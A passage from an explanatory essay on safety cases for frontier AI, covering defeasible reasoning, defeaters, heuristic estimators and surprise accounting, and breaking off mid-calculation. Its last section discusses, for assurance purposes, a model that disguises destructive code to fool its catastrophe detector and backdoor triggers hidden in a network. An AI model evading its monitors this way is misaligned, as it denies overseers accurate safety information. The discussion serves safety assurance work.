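# Defeasible explanations as evidence in AI safety cases

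## What is a safety case, and when is its evidence defeasible?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Safety cases are common in nuclear power and aviation, and governments and AI companies have more recently begun to consider them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual process, in which the developer writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to deploy, an independent party reviews it, and a board or a regulator then decides. A case has objectives (for example, a ceiling on the yearly probability of a fatal accident), arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope within which the case applies.

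Under older safety regulation, manufacturers followed set design standards and inspectors checked that they had. A series of accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s weakened trust in this approach. Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, criticize it because companies filled in checklists instead of working out what could go wrong, and because the emphasis on compliance held back new designs. Some fields still certify largely by checklist. The guideline DO-178C sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could bring down an airliner, and Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, observes that the list seems to work although nobody has a good explanation of why. A developer who writes a safety case has to provide that explanation, and reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them. Critics reply that a safety case can give false comfort, since a good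 one is hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence for the method, though most practitioners believe in it.

### From claim to evidence

Many safety engineers lay out a safety case in a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. A claim is a statement about the world that is either true or false. Evidence is a record, such as a test result, measurement or analysis. An argument is the stated reason why certain evidence or smaller claims are sufficient for a larger claim. A diagram of the case is a tree with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the ends of the branches.

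Kaas and Habli mention a lift with steel cables a hundred times stronger than the car and any load in it. With one cable, and a few invented details, this makes a small case:

- Main claim: the cable will not break while the lift carries passengers in this building.
- Subclaim: the cable can bear a hundred times the weight of the full car.
- Evidence: a laboratory pulled a sample of the cable until it broke and recorded the force.
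- Argument from evidence to subclaim: the sample came from the same reel as the cable in the shaft, so the two are equally strong.
- Argument from subclaim to main claim: a cable so much stronger than its load does not break.

*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) recommends arguing first from the evidence to a claim about something measured, and then from that claim to one about something useful. Here the laboratory measured a breaking force, but the passengers care whether the car falls. Before the case can begin, somebody has to make a value judgement about whether a hundredfold margin is enough or whether it should be a thousandfold.

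A full case for the lift would also cover the brakes, the doors and the motor. Splitting "the lift is safe" into claims about its parts adds a claim, that these parts are the only sources of danger. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a side-claim and want it written down, with evidence of its own. Much of the dispute below depends on side-claims like this one.

### Defeasible reasoning

Inferring "it will not break" from "this cable is very strong" is reasonable, but it is not a proof. Such reasoning is defeasible, meaning that present information justifies accepting the conclusion, but further information could overturn it even if all the premises are true. In the textbook example, birds generally fly and Tweety is a bird, so Tweety presumably flies. If we then learn that Tweety is a penguin, we drop the conclusion, although both premises are still true. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example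 of an emergency physician who revises a diagnosis as test results come in.

In deductive reasoning, if premises P entail a conclusion C, then P together with any further premise Q also entails C. Anyone who rejects the conclusion of a valid deduction therefore has to reject one of its premises. In defeasible reasoning, P can support C while P and Q together do not, so reviewers have to ask both whether each premise is true and what else might be true that would undermine the conclusion.

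A statistical estimate with an error bar is different again. Suppose the laboratory tests twenty samples from one reel and reports an average breaking force, give or take three per cent. The three per cent reflects how much samples from that reel differ. If the installers fitted a cable from another reel, its strength may lie far outside the interval, and testing a thousand more samples would narrow the interval but would not correct the error. An engineer could put a probability on a mix-up of reels and widen the interval to match, but only after somebody has thought of the mix-up.

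Rushby's lecture slides, *Must Assurance be Indefeasible?*, make the same distinction. Weak evidence, such as evidence from few tests, lowers confidence by an amount that probability can help to manage. If the developer has missed a hazard, confidence collapses once the hazard is discovered. Rushby describes a defeasible case as one with gaps of unknown size.

### Three kinds of defeater

A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of a case. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting from undercutting defeaters, and safety engineers later added a third type, undermining defeaters. Each type gives a reason to doubt a different part of the lift case.

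A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false. If, according to the maintenance log, this cable model snapped last winter in an identical lift under an ordinary load, that counts directly against the main claim, whatever the laboratory found.

An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. For example, the force gauge may have been out of calibration on the day of the test. The cable could still be as strong as claimed, but the recorded figure is no longer good evidence that it is.

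An undercutting defeater undermines the inference from evidence to claim without showing that either is false. Suppose a safety case argues that a hoist cable will hold because a laboratory measured the strength of a new cable by pulling it once, in a straight line. In use, the cable bends over a pulley many times a day, and metal that bends repeatedly can crack at loads far below its original strength. The measurement may be accurate and the cable may hold for decades, but its strength when new is a poor reason to believe that it will. A reviewer who only checks each stated fact will miss a defeater like this, because the facts are all correct.

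In practice, people often have a doubt before they can classify it. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an engineer who suspects that a mathematical check of some software mishandled processes running at the same time. At first nobody knows whether the fault lies in the claim, the evidence or the argument. Rushby does not find these three labels very helpful. He cares more that reviewers have a systematic way to raise challenges and that the case records the answers. Defeaters can themselves be defeated, as when the lift company produces fatigue tests on bent cable. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, builds a method on this. He defines confidence as the absence of doubt, so confidence in a case grows as its developers identify and eliminate doubts.

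### Must a safety case be indefeasible?

Rushby uses a story from Bertrand Russell to explain how far the elimination has to go. Alice looks at a clock that reads two and believes that it is two o'clock. It is, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has a reason for it, but she is right by luck. Rushby thinks she went wrong because she never considered that the clock might be faulty and never looked for evidence about it. He therefore requires a safety case to be indefeasible, which means that its authors have considered every contingency so thoroughly that no new information would change the verdict or, more realistically, that they cannot imagine any that would.

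The strictness comes from aviation, where regulators want no catastrophic failure in the whole operating life of an aircraft type, perhaps a hundred million flights or more. Let p be the probability that the system has no relevant faults, and q the probability that a faulty system fails on any one flight. The probability of surviving n flights is then

p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ.

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first does not depend on n. If scrutiny of the design justifies p = 0.9, the fleet has at least a 90 per cent chance of completing its entire life without such a failure. A thousand test flights alone could never establish this. Rushby adds that flight tests and early service must also support the second term, since we would expect one in ten aircraft types certified at 0.9 to be faulty. The value of p has to come from the safety case, and an overlooked defeater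 can remove the entire justification for it.

One practical requirement of the criterion is that every step from subclaims to a claim should be deductive, meaning that the subclaims jointly entail the claim. Rushby argues for this by considering a step in which subclaims p₁ to pₙ merely suggest a claim c. There must then be a missing assumption a that would make the step valid if added, and if nobody can imagine one, the step is a fallacy. Anyone who knows what a is should state it in the case, and anyone who doesn't can't say how much doubt it carries.

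Engineers usually make an inductive step deductive by adding a claim of completeness. For example, an engineer who has dealt with twelve hazards adds the subclaim "these twelve are the only hazards". The doubt then moves to the evidence for that subclaim, and reviewers can ask how the team searched for hazards, how diligently it searched, and how well the method has worked before. Each piece of evidence must also pass some threshold of credibility, and independent reviewers must look for defeaters.

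A safety case can be indefeasible even if some doubts remain. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a system that tolerates two simultaneous faults, where a third is possible but very unlikely. The developer may accept that risk if the decision is deliberate and documented. A case is defeasible if it contains doubts that nobody noticed, or doubts that somebody noticed but neither resolved nor explicitly accepted.

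Kaas and Habli, of the University of York's Institute for Safe Autonomy, use a different standard for when a belief is good enough. They argue that people can know a system is safe, rather than merely believe it, when the belief is true and comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs. The evidence may still be defeasible. Their running example is an AI system that predicts when a hospital patient can come off a ventilator. Staff trained on the system at one hospital may know that it is acceptably safe there, but the claim may fail if the system is moved to another hospital or used by untrained staff. Kaas and Habli think it is good for safety claims to be open to challenge in this way, because they should stay under scrutiny. A developer who follows their approach has to show that the methods behind the evidence are reliable, state the conditions under which the claim holds,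 and reassess the claim when those conditions change.

The two positions are closer than their vocabulary suggests. Kaas and Habli argue against infallible knowledge, the kind that could not have been false, and set indefeasibility aside as a separate notion. Rushby grants that every safety case is, strictly speaking, inductive, because nobody is omniscient. They disagree about doubts that nobody has examined. Suppose Alice's clock had been running and was of a make that rarely stops. On the reliability view, she knows the time even if she never considered that the clock might have stopped. By Rushby's standard, her justification is inadequate until she has considered that possibility.

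### Can the strict standard be met for a large neural network?

Rushby recognized in 2017 that his criterion depends on engineers being able to predict both the system and its surroundings. Aircraft makers work hard to maintain that predictability. They use as many as thirty separately certified control laws for different phases of flight, because regulators consider a single self-adjusting law too unpredictable. Software that learns from data, such as the vision system of a self-driving car, is opaque by comparison. Kaas and Habli point out that a person can see every connection and weight in a network and still not know why it produces its outputs.

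In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried Bloomfield and Rushby's method on part of a published template for an inability argument, which claims that a frontier model lacks the capability to do a particular harm, in this case to enable serious cyberattacks. The fragment had seven components, with invented details. To have 95 per cent confidence in its conclusion, they needed 99.3 per cent confidence in each component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. They expect this level of confidence to be even harder to reach for a full case. The calculation assumes that the components are independent and that all of them must hold, so several separate arguments for the same claim might reduce the confidence needed in each. Bloomfield and Rushby also put little weight on the absolute numbers. But the calculation shows how quickly small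 doubts add up, and it includes only the doubts that somebody has listed.

Unlisted defeaters are the main obstacle. For an aircraft, the claim "these are the only hazards" can rest on well-understood physics and on hazard analysis methods with a long record. The matching subclaim for a large network would be something like "these are the only mechanisms inside it that bear on this behaviour", and there is no comparable record to support it. A safety case for such a network therefore cannot meet the indefeasibility criterion if the criterion is read literally.

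Rushby would still require a safety case to be indefeasible, because the requirement obliges people to try to think of everything. For unpredictable systems, he proposes lowering the threshold for evidence and adding monitors and simpler backup systems that take over when an assumption fails. The monitors add something useful, but lower thresholds help less than they seem to, at least for a neural network, because the weakest evidence is the evidence that nothing has been missed. A case that passes with these lower thresholds is very nearly a defeasible case.

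So a developer may have to work with defeasible evidence anyway, and one proposed kind, the heuristic explanation, is defeasible by construction. A heuristic explanation is a formal account of a network's structure. It assumes that no further structure matters, and on that basis gives a best estimate of, for instance, how often the network will do something catastrophic. Unlike a proof, it can be defeated by someone pointing out structure that it left out. In Rushby's terms, everyone knows roughly what the missing assumption a is from the start, namely that nothing relevant remains to be found. Can such an explanation be evidence in a safety case?

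## How does a heuristic explanation arrive at an estimate that can be overturned?

Mathematicians often have a good estimate of a quantity long before anyone can prove it. The usual example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many of them, but a short argument gives a rough count of those below any number N. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) use this argument in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* to introduce a kind of reasoning that they want to make exact. They wrote the paper at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which hopes to apply such reasoning to neural networks.

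By the prime number theorem, a random whole number x between 1 and N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm, and x + 2 is about as likely to be prime. If we have no information about how the two events are related, we can treat them as independent and multiply their probabilities. This gives a probability of about 1/ln²N that both are prime, or about N/ln²N twin prime pairs below N. Christiano and colleagues call this default the presumption of independence. If we have estimates for A and for B and know of no relation between them, we take the product as our estimate for both together, and we revise it if we later notice a relation.

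Every prime except 2 is odd, so if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is odd too. An odd number is twice as likely to be prime as a number picked at random, so the estimated chance that x + 2 is prime doubles. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. A random number has a 2/3 chance of not being divisible by 3, but if x is a prime above 3, the chance for x + 2 is only 1/2, so the estimate is multiplied by 3/4. The same calculation gives factors of 15/16 for the prime 5, 35/36 for 7, and closer and closer to 1 for larger primes. Together, these corrections raise the original estimate by about 30 per cent. The actual counts agree with the corrected figure, and number theorists would be astonished by another large correction, but they cannot rule one out.

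We can apply the same reasoning to pairs (x, x + 1) in which both numbers are prime. It again gives N/ln²N, or about 5,200 pairs below a million, and probability 1 that there are infinitely many. But there is only one such pair, 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Parity is an undercutting defeater here because it removes our reason for multiplying the two densities, even though both are still correct.

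### Chance and defeasibility

Christiano and colleagues distinguish two ways an estimate like this can be wrong. The first is chance. Each starting number between 10,000 and 10,100 has roughly a 1 in 100 chance of beginning a twin prime pair, so we expect about one pair, and finding none or three would not be surprising. The second is that the estimate is defeasible, meaning it could change completely if someone noticed a reason why x being prime and x + 2 being prime are correlated.

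The probability an argument produces accounts only for chance. In the example of consecutive numbers, the argument gave a false statement a probability of 1, even though nobody had made an arithmetical error. If a heuristic explanation puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a million, that figure holds only if nobody has missed any relevant structure, and it doesn't include the chance that somebody has. Similarly, the lift engineer's error bar didn't account for the possibility of a mix-up of reels.

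Fermat's Last Theorem provides an example of how a heuristic estimate changes as new considerations are added. The theorem, which has been proved, is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. A heuristic argument treats "x is a sum of two nth powers" and "x is an nth power" as independent events and adds up the chances, over all x, that both are true. For n = 4, this gives a 2.8 per cent probability that a solution exists. Checking a small case lowers the estimate to 2.3 per cent, and noticing that any multiple of a solution is also a solution lowers it to 1.4 per cent. Two further corrections raise it to 2.2 per cent.

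For n = 3, however, the argument gives probability 1 that there is a solution, and there is none. By the same estimate, a search through numbers up to a million should have found about three solutions and had about a 5 per cent chance of finding none, so finding none was only a hint that something was wrong. The argument misses an algebraic identity that turns any solution into a larger one. A closer analysis shows that every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions there are none at all. Once we know this, the estimate drops from 1 to 0.

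Christiano and colleagues think that such a reversal is unusual, and they give a good example of a heuristic argument that was right. In 1769 Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions. The heuristic argument predicts infinitely many, very thinly spread, and in 1988 Noam Elkies showed that Euler was wrong. The smallest solution has d = 422,481. Christiano and colleagues also took a random sample from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and judged that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75 per cent of the conjectures. They warn against taking that number too seriously, since they were judging their own arguments without a formal standard, and it measures how often an argument is available, not how often it is right. On Kaas and Habli's view, a good belief comes from a reliable process, so a track record of this sort is what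 matters. Number theory has one because people have studied the primes for thousands of years, far longer than anyone has studied a neural network.

### From proof verifier to heuristic estimator

Christiano and colleagues formalize this reasoning by starting from how logicians formalize proof. A proof verifier is a program that takes a statement and a purported proof of it, and returns "true", "false" or, if the proof is invalid, no verdict. A heuristic estimator, written G or Ẽ, is a program that takes a formally defined quantity Y and a set of heuristic explanations π₁, …, πₙ, and returns a number.

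A heuristic estimator returns a number even when nobody has supplied an explanation, whereas a verifier returns nothing until it has a valid proof. The estimator also has to combine explanations, because one person may point out structure that raises an estimate and another may point out structure that lowers it. A verifier never needs to combine proofs, since one valid proof settles the question. The estimator does not look for structure itself, so its output can only be as good as the explanations people give it.

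*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before anyone has computed a square root, there is no reason to favour any digit from 0 to 9, and their average is 4.5, so the heuristic estimator G should return 20 × 4.5 = 90. If an explanation then shows that the digit for √101 is 5, the estimate becomes 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. If another shows that the digit for √102 is 4, the estimate returns to 90. Once all twenty digits are known, the estimate is 78, the exact value of Y.

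For a neural network, the explanation would describe structure in the weights instead of digits. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) pictures it as written in a formal language, and it could be as large and as incomprehensible to a person as the network. In that case, reviewers could not judge the explanation by reading it and would rely on G to turn it into a number.

Christiano and colleagues want an estimate that is deduced from how a circuit works, in the hope that it will show why the circuit does what it does. Running the circuit on random inputs and counting the outputs doesn't explain its behaviour. Counting would also take around 2²⁵⁶ samples to tell a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹², which an argument from the circuit's structure can sometimes do quickly. They concede that counting is sometimes better evidence. If a circuit outputs 1 on each of a thousand random inputs,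 its output is almost certainly 1 on most inputs, and no overlooked consideration could overturn that conclusion.

### A circuit with three inputs

Logic circuits are a convenient place to try this out, because they are built from simple parts and anyone can check the answer on a small one. The task is to estimate how often a circuit outputs 1 when each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Christiano and colleagues give an example with three inputs, z₁, z₂ and z₃. The following circuit fits their figures:

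- S is 1 if z₁ and z₃ differ.
- A is 1 if S is 1 and at least one of z₁ and z₂ is 1.
- B is 1 if S is 1 and at least one of z₂ and z₃ is 1.
- The output is 1 if A and B differ.

The simplest estimator works through the gates in order and treats the inputs to each gate as independent. S is 1 with probability 1/2. At least one of z₁ and z₂ is 1 with probability 3/4, so A is 1 with probability 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, as is B. Both figures happen to be exactly right. The output is 1 if A is 1 and B is 0, or the other way round, so the estimate is (3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64, or about 0.47. Trying all eight inputs shows that the true probability is 2/8, since only (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) produce a 1.

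The error occurs at the last gate. A and B both depend on S, so they tend to be 1 together. If they were independent, both would be 1 with probability 9/64, but the true probability is 16/64. The probability that they differ is 3/8 + 3/8 minus twice the true probability that both are 1, which is 48/64 − 32/64 = 16/64, or 2/8.

An explanation of this circuit might first point out only that A and B share the input S. Half the time S is 0, and then the output is 0. In the other half, A and B are each 1 with probability 3/4, and if we still presume that they are otherwise independent, they differ with probability 3/8. This gives an estimate of 1/2 × 3/8 = 12/64, which is much closer to the truth than 30/64 but too low. The explanation might then add that when S is 1, exactly one of z₁ and z₃ is 1, so A and B differ exactly when z₂ is 0. That happens half the time, so the estimate becomes 1/2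 × 1/2 = 2/8, or 16/64. Here we can see that 12/64 was wrong by checking all eight possible inputs. In a large network we could not check them all, and we could not tell from the calculation alone that its result was wrong.

### What would a good estimator have to satisfy?

Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a reasonable estimator should have:

- If the quantity is simply a constant c, the estimate is c.
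- Estimates are linear, so that the estimate for aX + bY is a times the estimate for X plus b times the estimate for Y.
- The estimator respects proofs. Someone who has a proof that Y is at least zero can turn it into an explanation that keeps the estimate at zero or above, whatever other explanations people add.
- An irrelevant explanation leaves the estimate unchanged.
- Repeating or reordering the explanations also leaves it unchanged.
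- If the explanations give no reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate for XY is the product of the two estimates.

They state the properties about irrelevance and independence only informally, because nobody has an exact definition of "irrelevant" or of "no reason to think".

The list excludes some natural estimators. Suppose an estimator accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds and returns the midpoint of the best bounds. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. The midpoint estimate for AB is 1/2, though 1/4 would be sensible. The estimates for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) are also 1/2. Exactly one of these four products is 1 and the others are 0, so they add up to 1, but the four estimates add up to 2.

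Christiano and colleagues do not require every new explanation to bring the estimate closer to the truth, because even an ideal reasoner could not meet that requirement. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and we know nothing else about them, so we estimate their sum as 0. Then somebody proves that A = 1, and we raise our estimate to 1. If B and C both turn out to be −1, the sum is −1, and a valid proof has made our estimate worse. This happens by bad luck here, but someone who chooses which explanations to present could cause it on purpose.

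In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six properties. The closest was their own method, cumulant propagation, which has all of them except respect for proofs. It works through a circuit and tracks averages, covariances between pairs of values, and similar measures for larger groups. The explanation lists which of these to track, and the method sets the others to zero.

The method can produce impossible estimates. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and the covariance is 0.9 for X and Y and for Y and Z. If the explanation does not list the covariance of X and Z, the method takes it to be 0. It then estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2, though a square can't be negative. A better guess is that X and Z are related only through Y, which gives a covariance of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and an estimate of 0.42. This repair works for pairs of variables, but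 for larger groups Christiano and colleagues know of none that avoids an exponential increase in computing time. Rounding negative estimates up to zero throws away information, and a simple version of it breaks linearity. The same fault can produce "probabilities" below 0 or above 1 for a logic circuit, which would be awkward in a safety case that sets a limit on the probability of a catastrophe.

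Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an estimator for logic circuits that is linear and respects proofs. The estimator lists the linear constraints its estimates must meet, including those that connect a circuit to versions of it with some inputs fixed, then finds numbers that satisfy them all. But explanations that carry no information can shift its estimates, so linearity and respect for proofs are not enough to single out a sensible estimator.

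### Can an estimator predict its own errors?

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues looked for a further property that would rule out such behaviour. Their idea is that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If you expect that tomorrow's evidence will raise your estimate, you should raise it today. In probability theory the law of iterated expectations captures this, and they write the analogous condition for an estimator as

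G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′),

where Π is a set of explanations and Π′ is some part of it. In the example of the square roots, G starts at 90. If we ask it, before anyone has computed a digit, what it will return once it has the digit for √101, it should answer 90. The estimate may go up or down, but on average it should stay put.

The formula is a problem because it makes G estimate its own output. A programmer could satisfy it by adding a special rule that recognizes questions of this form and returns the required answer, without making the rest of the program any more reasonable. Even without such a rule, G is likely to be complicated, so a condition on how it estimates itself is hard to use when designing it.

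They therefore tried a condition that refers to the outside world, namely that G's errors should average to zero over some known collection of problems. But even in one simple setting, finding the best linear combination of two easy estimates is #P-hard, so computer scientists believe no fast algorithm can do it. They also found no principled way to choose the collection of problems.

Another test case, the permanent of a matrix, shows why combining explanations is difficult. To get the permanent, we pick one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiply them, and add up the products for every way of picking. For a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 0), the permanent is 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. There are two ways of picking, and the average entry is 1, so a crude estimate is 2 × 1 × 1 = 2. If someone points out that the entries must come from different rows, we can use the row averages,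 1.5 and 0.5, and get 2 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.5. Pointing out that they must come from different columns also gives 1.5. The difficulty is deciding what the estimate should be when we know both facts.

One natural answer is to apply both corrections to the crude estimate, which gives 1.5 × 1.5 / 2 = 1.125. This is close to the true value, and the method never returns a negative number when all the entries are positive. But its errors do not average to zero over any natural collection of matrices that Christiano, Hilton and colleagues know of. A combination chosen by linear regression does have errors that average to zero, but it can return a negative number for a matrix with no negative entries. The researchers conclude that their condition is not the right one. They still find it plausible that a suitable property exists, but they do not offer one. ARC's 2025 progress update described a turn towards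 the more concrete goal of outperforming random sampling as a way to understand a network's outputs.

Nobody has a general-purpose estimator G that a regulator could adopt as a standard. This matters more because an explanation of a large network would have many parts that bear on the same quantity, and two competent teams could combine the same parts by different rules and report different probabilities. A developer who submits such an estimate therefore has to defend the estimator as well as the explanation, and would have to do so for a limited class of networks and quantities.

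### Surprise accounting

Whichever estimator people use, they also need a way to tell whether they have found enough structure. In ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), Jacob Hilton proposes measuring this in bits of surprise. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit. A better explanation has a lower total, which is the surprise in the explanation itself (roughly the number of things that had to work out for no apparent reason) plus the surprise that remains in the behaviour once we have the explanation.

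Hilton works through a circuit whose top and bottom halves have the same shape and take the same eight inputs. The top half is made of AND and OR gates, with NOT gates scattered among them. A final gate joins the two halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could have been TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits. The first step in explaining them is that the final gate is an OR gate rather than an AND gate, which takes one bit to specify. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so the surprise of each TRUE falls to log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits, and the surprise of all 256 falls to 106.25 bits. Adding the bit for the gate gives a total of 107.25 bits.

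Next, the NOT gates follow a pattern. We can pair each input to a gate in the top half with the corresponding input in the bottom half, and the two inputs to the final gate with each other. In the first layer, exactly one input in each pair has a NOT gate. In later layers, either both have one or neither does. There are 15 pairs, so the pattern takes 15 bits to state. It makes the two halves tend to disagree. The correlation between them is −1 in the first layer and halves at each later layer, as long as we don't know whether the paired gates are of the same type. By the final gate it is −0.125, which raises the chance of TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78125. The remaining surprise is about 91.17 bits, and the total is 107.17.

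Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. There are seven such pairs, so this adds seven bits to the total. Given both patterns, De Morgan's laws make the bottom half the negation of the top half. Either a statement or its negation is always true, so the circuit must output TRUE and there is no surprise left to explain.

| Structure pointed out so far | Bits to state it | Estimated chance of TRUE | Bits remaining | Total |
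|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 256 | 256 |
| Final gate is OR | 1 | 0.75 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Pattern of NOT gates as well | 16 | 0.78125 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Pattern of AND and OR gates as well | 23 | 1 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation is a proof, unlike the first OR-gate explanation. In other cases, even the best explanation may not be a proof. For example, ARC expects that we can't do better than treating the output of a cryptographic hash function as random.

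The method also gives brute force a poor score. Checking all 256 inputs proves that the circuit always outputs TRUE, but each check comes out right for no apparent reason, so the total surprise is still 256 bits. Christiano and colleagues suggested an early version of this scoring in 2022, when they observed that an exhaustive proof is as surprising as the fact it is meant to explain. A table of memorized answers can still be an acceptable explanation of a network if the network memorized them and no other explanation has a lower total.

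### When can the search for structure stop?

Stopping when new discoveries no longer lower the total by much can miss large reductions. In Hilton's circuit, finding the pattern of NOT gates lowered the total by less than a tenth of a bit on its own, but combining that pattern with the next one made a further reduction of 84 bits possible.

Hilton suggests comparing the total with the amount of optimisation that went into producing the behaviour. He made the top half of his circuit at random, copied and negated it to make the bottom half, and joined the two with an OR gate. This fixed seven gates, whether a NOT gate went in each of 15 places, and the type of the final gate, which makes 23 yes-or-no choices. A random circuit of the same shape would match on all of them about once in eight million tries. The explanation's total is also 23 bits, so it accounts for everything Hilton did to make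 the circuit output TRUE. If the total were much higher, we would suspect that the behaviour had a simpler explanation, but when the two figures match, there is no reason to expect a better one.

A pattern may exist even when we have no reason to expect one. Hilton allows that his construction might have been redundant in a way he did not notice, or that a pattern might have arisen by chance. The count also depends on what we regard as a free choice. Counting one bit for the OR gate assumes that the only alternative was an AND gate and that both were equally likely. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues wrote that they did not know how to measure the surprise of an explanation in general. A good score also does not protect the estimator from explanations selected to mislead it.

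It is also harder to know how much optimisation took place in a trained network. Hilton could count his own choices, but a network's choices come out of a long training process. ARC expects to have to fit the explanation in parallel with training to keep track of them, including any backdoor that somebody has put in. This count would have to be very exact. Suppose a hidden trigger changes the network's output on one input in a million. Since 2²⁰ is about a million, it takes only about 20 bits to specify that input. Unless the developer can measure both the explanation and the optimisation to within 20 bits, the two totals can appear to match even though the explanation omits the trigger.

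## Where would such an explanation stand in a safety case?

A developer with a heuristic explanation of a large network and an agreed estimator to apply to it would still have only a single number. A safety case needs several other claims before that number can support a decision.

The following case is an illustration with invented details. A company wants to let a model write and run code on its customers' servers. An output counts as catastrophic if it destroys a customer's data beyond recovery. The company has a catastrophe detector, which is a second program that reads an output and marks it as catastrophic or not. It also has a heuristic explanation of how the model and the detector behave together on a stated distribution of inputs. The main claim is that, in this deployment, the chance of a catastrophic output is below one in a billion per input. It rests on five subclaims:

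| Subclaim | Possible evidence | Likely defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The detector marks every catastrophic output | Tests on outputs that experts have labelled | The model produces harmful code that looks harmless to the detector |
| The stated distribution matches the inputs in deployment | Records from a trial with customers | Customers find new uses, or attackers search for inputs that cause harm |
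| The estimator is sound | Its results on networks small enough to check | Its rule for combining parts of an explanation fails on this network |
| The explanation misses nothing that matters | Surprise accounting, and a search by a separate team | Someone finds a relation between parts that the explanation treats as unrelated |
| The resulting number is low enough | The estimator's output | The number leaves out the chance that the argument behind it is flawed |

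The estimate is of how often the detector marks an output, which can differ greatly from how often a catastrophe happens. ARC points out that a model smarter than its detector could find ways to fool it. If the model destroyed data on one input in ten million and disguised every such output, the detector would mark none of them. An estimate near zero would then be correct even though the main claim was false. ARC hopes to address this with mechanistic anomaly detection. An explanation of why the detector usually marks nothing would let a program flag any input on which the detector marks nothing for an unusual reason. But the explanation would then support two subclaims, so one gap in it could undermine both.

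The company could try to avoid the estimate by running the detector on every output in deployment and blocking whatever it marks. ARC objects that a careful detector may take much longer to run than the model does.

For the second subclaim, engineers usually state an operational design domain, the conditions under which they claim the system is safe. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, adds that they usually consider harm from intended use and not from attacks. A model that the public can use will be attacked, and a low probability of failure on ordinary inputs gives little protection against someone who searches for the rare input that works. ARC gives the extreme example of a model that misbehaves when it sees the factors of the number RSA-2048. The developer can't test the model on that input because nobody can yet factor a number that large, but somebody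 may be able to later.

The estimator can't determine whether the explanation omits anything important, and ARC does not require it to check that the claims in an explanation are accurate. Suppose a training process tries many networks and happens to keep one with an unusually high rate of catastrophe. A second program that tracks the training can record this in the explanation, but there may be no short argument that would let the estimator confirm it, so it has to accept the record. Reviewers would therefore have to examine how the company produced the explanation.

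### Why 10⁻¹⁸ is the wrong number to enter

In ARC's example, the detector marks an output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold. For the company, these might be that the output deletes the data, deletes the backups, and switches off the alarm that alerts an operator. Each condition holds on one input in a million. ARC supposes that we understand the model and its inputs well enough to treat the conditions as independent, so we can multiply their probabilities to get a 10⁻¹⁸ chance that all three hold.

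Estimating this by sampling whole outputs would take about 10¹⁸ samples, while estimating the three rates separately would take about three million. In practice the company would want more than three million, because a million samples for one condition contain only one hit on average and have a 37 per cent chance of containing none. But even a hundred million samples for each condition would be a tiny fraction of 10¹⁸.

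ARC adds that the conditions are only approximately independent, with small random deviations that their structure doesn't predict. A deviation much smaller than one in a million can still be far larger than 10⁻¹⁸.

The more general problem is that 10⁻¹⁸ is the chance of a catastrophe if the argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, discuss this mistake in assessments of rare disasters, such as the risk that a particle collider destroys the Earth. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

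P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A).

The total risk is the risk if the argument holds times the chance that it holds, plus the risk if it fails times the chance that it fails. Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts a risk at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

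For the company, suppose for now that the other subclaims hold and that we have 99 per cent trust in the explanation. We also need a fallback risk, which is the risk if the explanation is wrong about independence. All three conditions can't hold together more often than any one of them does, so the fallback risk is at most 10⁻⁶, however closely they are related. Taking the worst case, the total is

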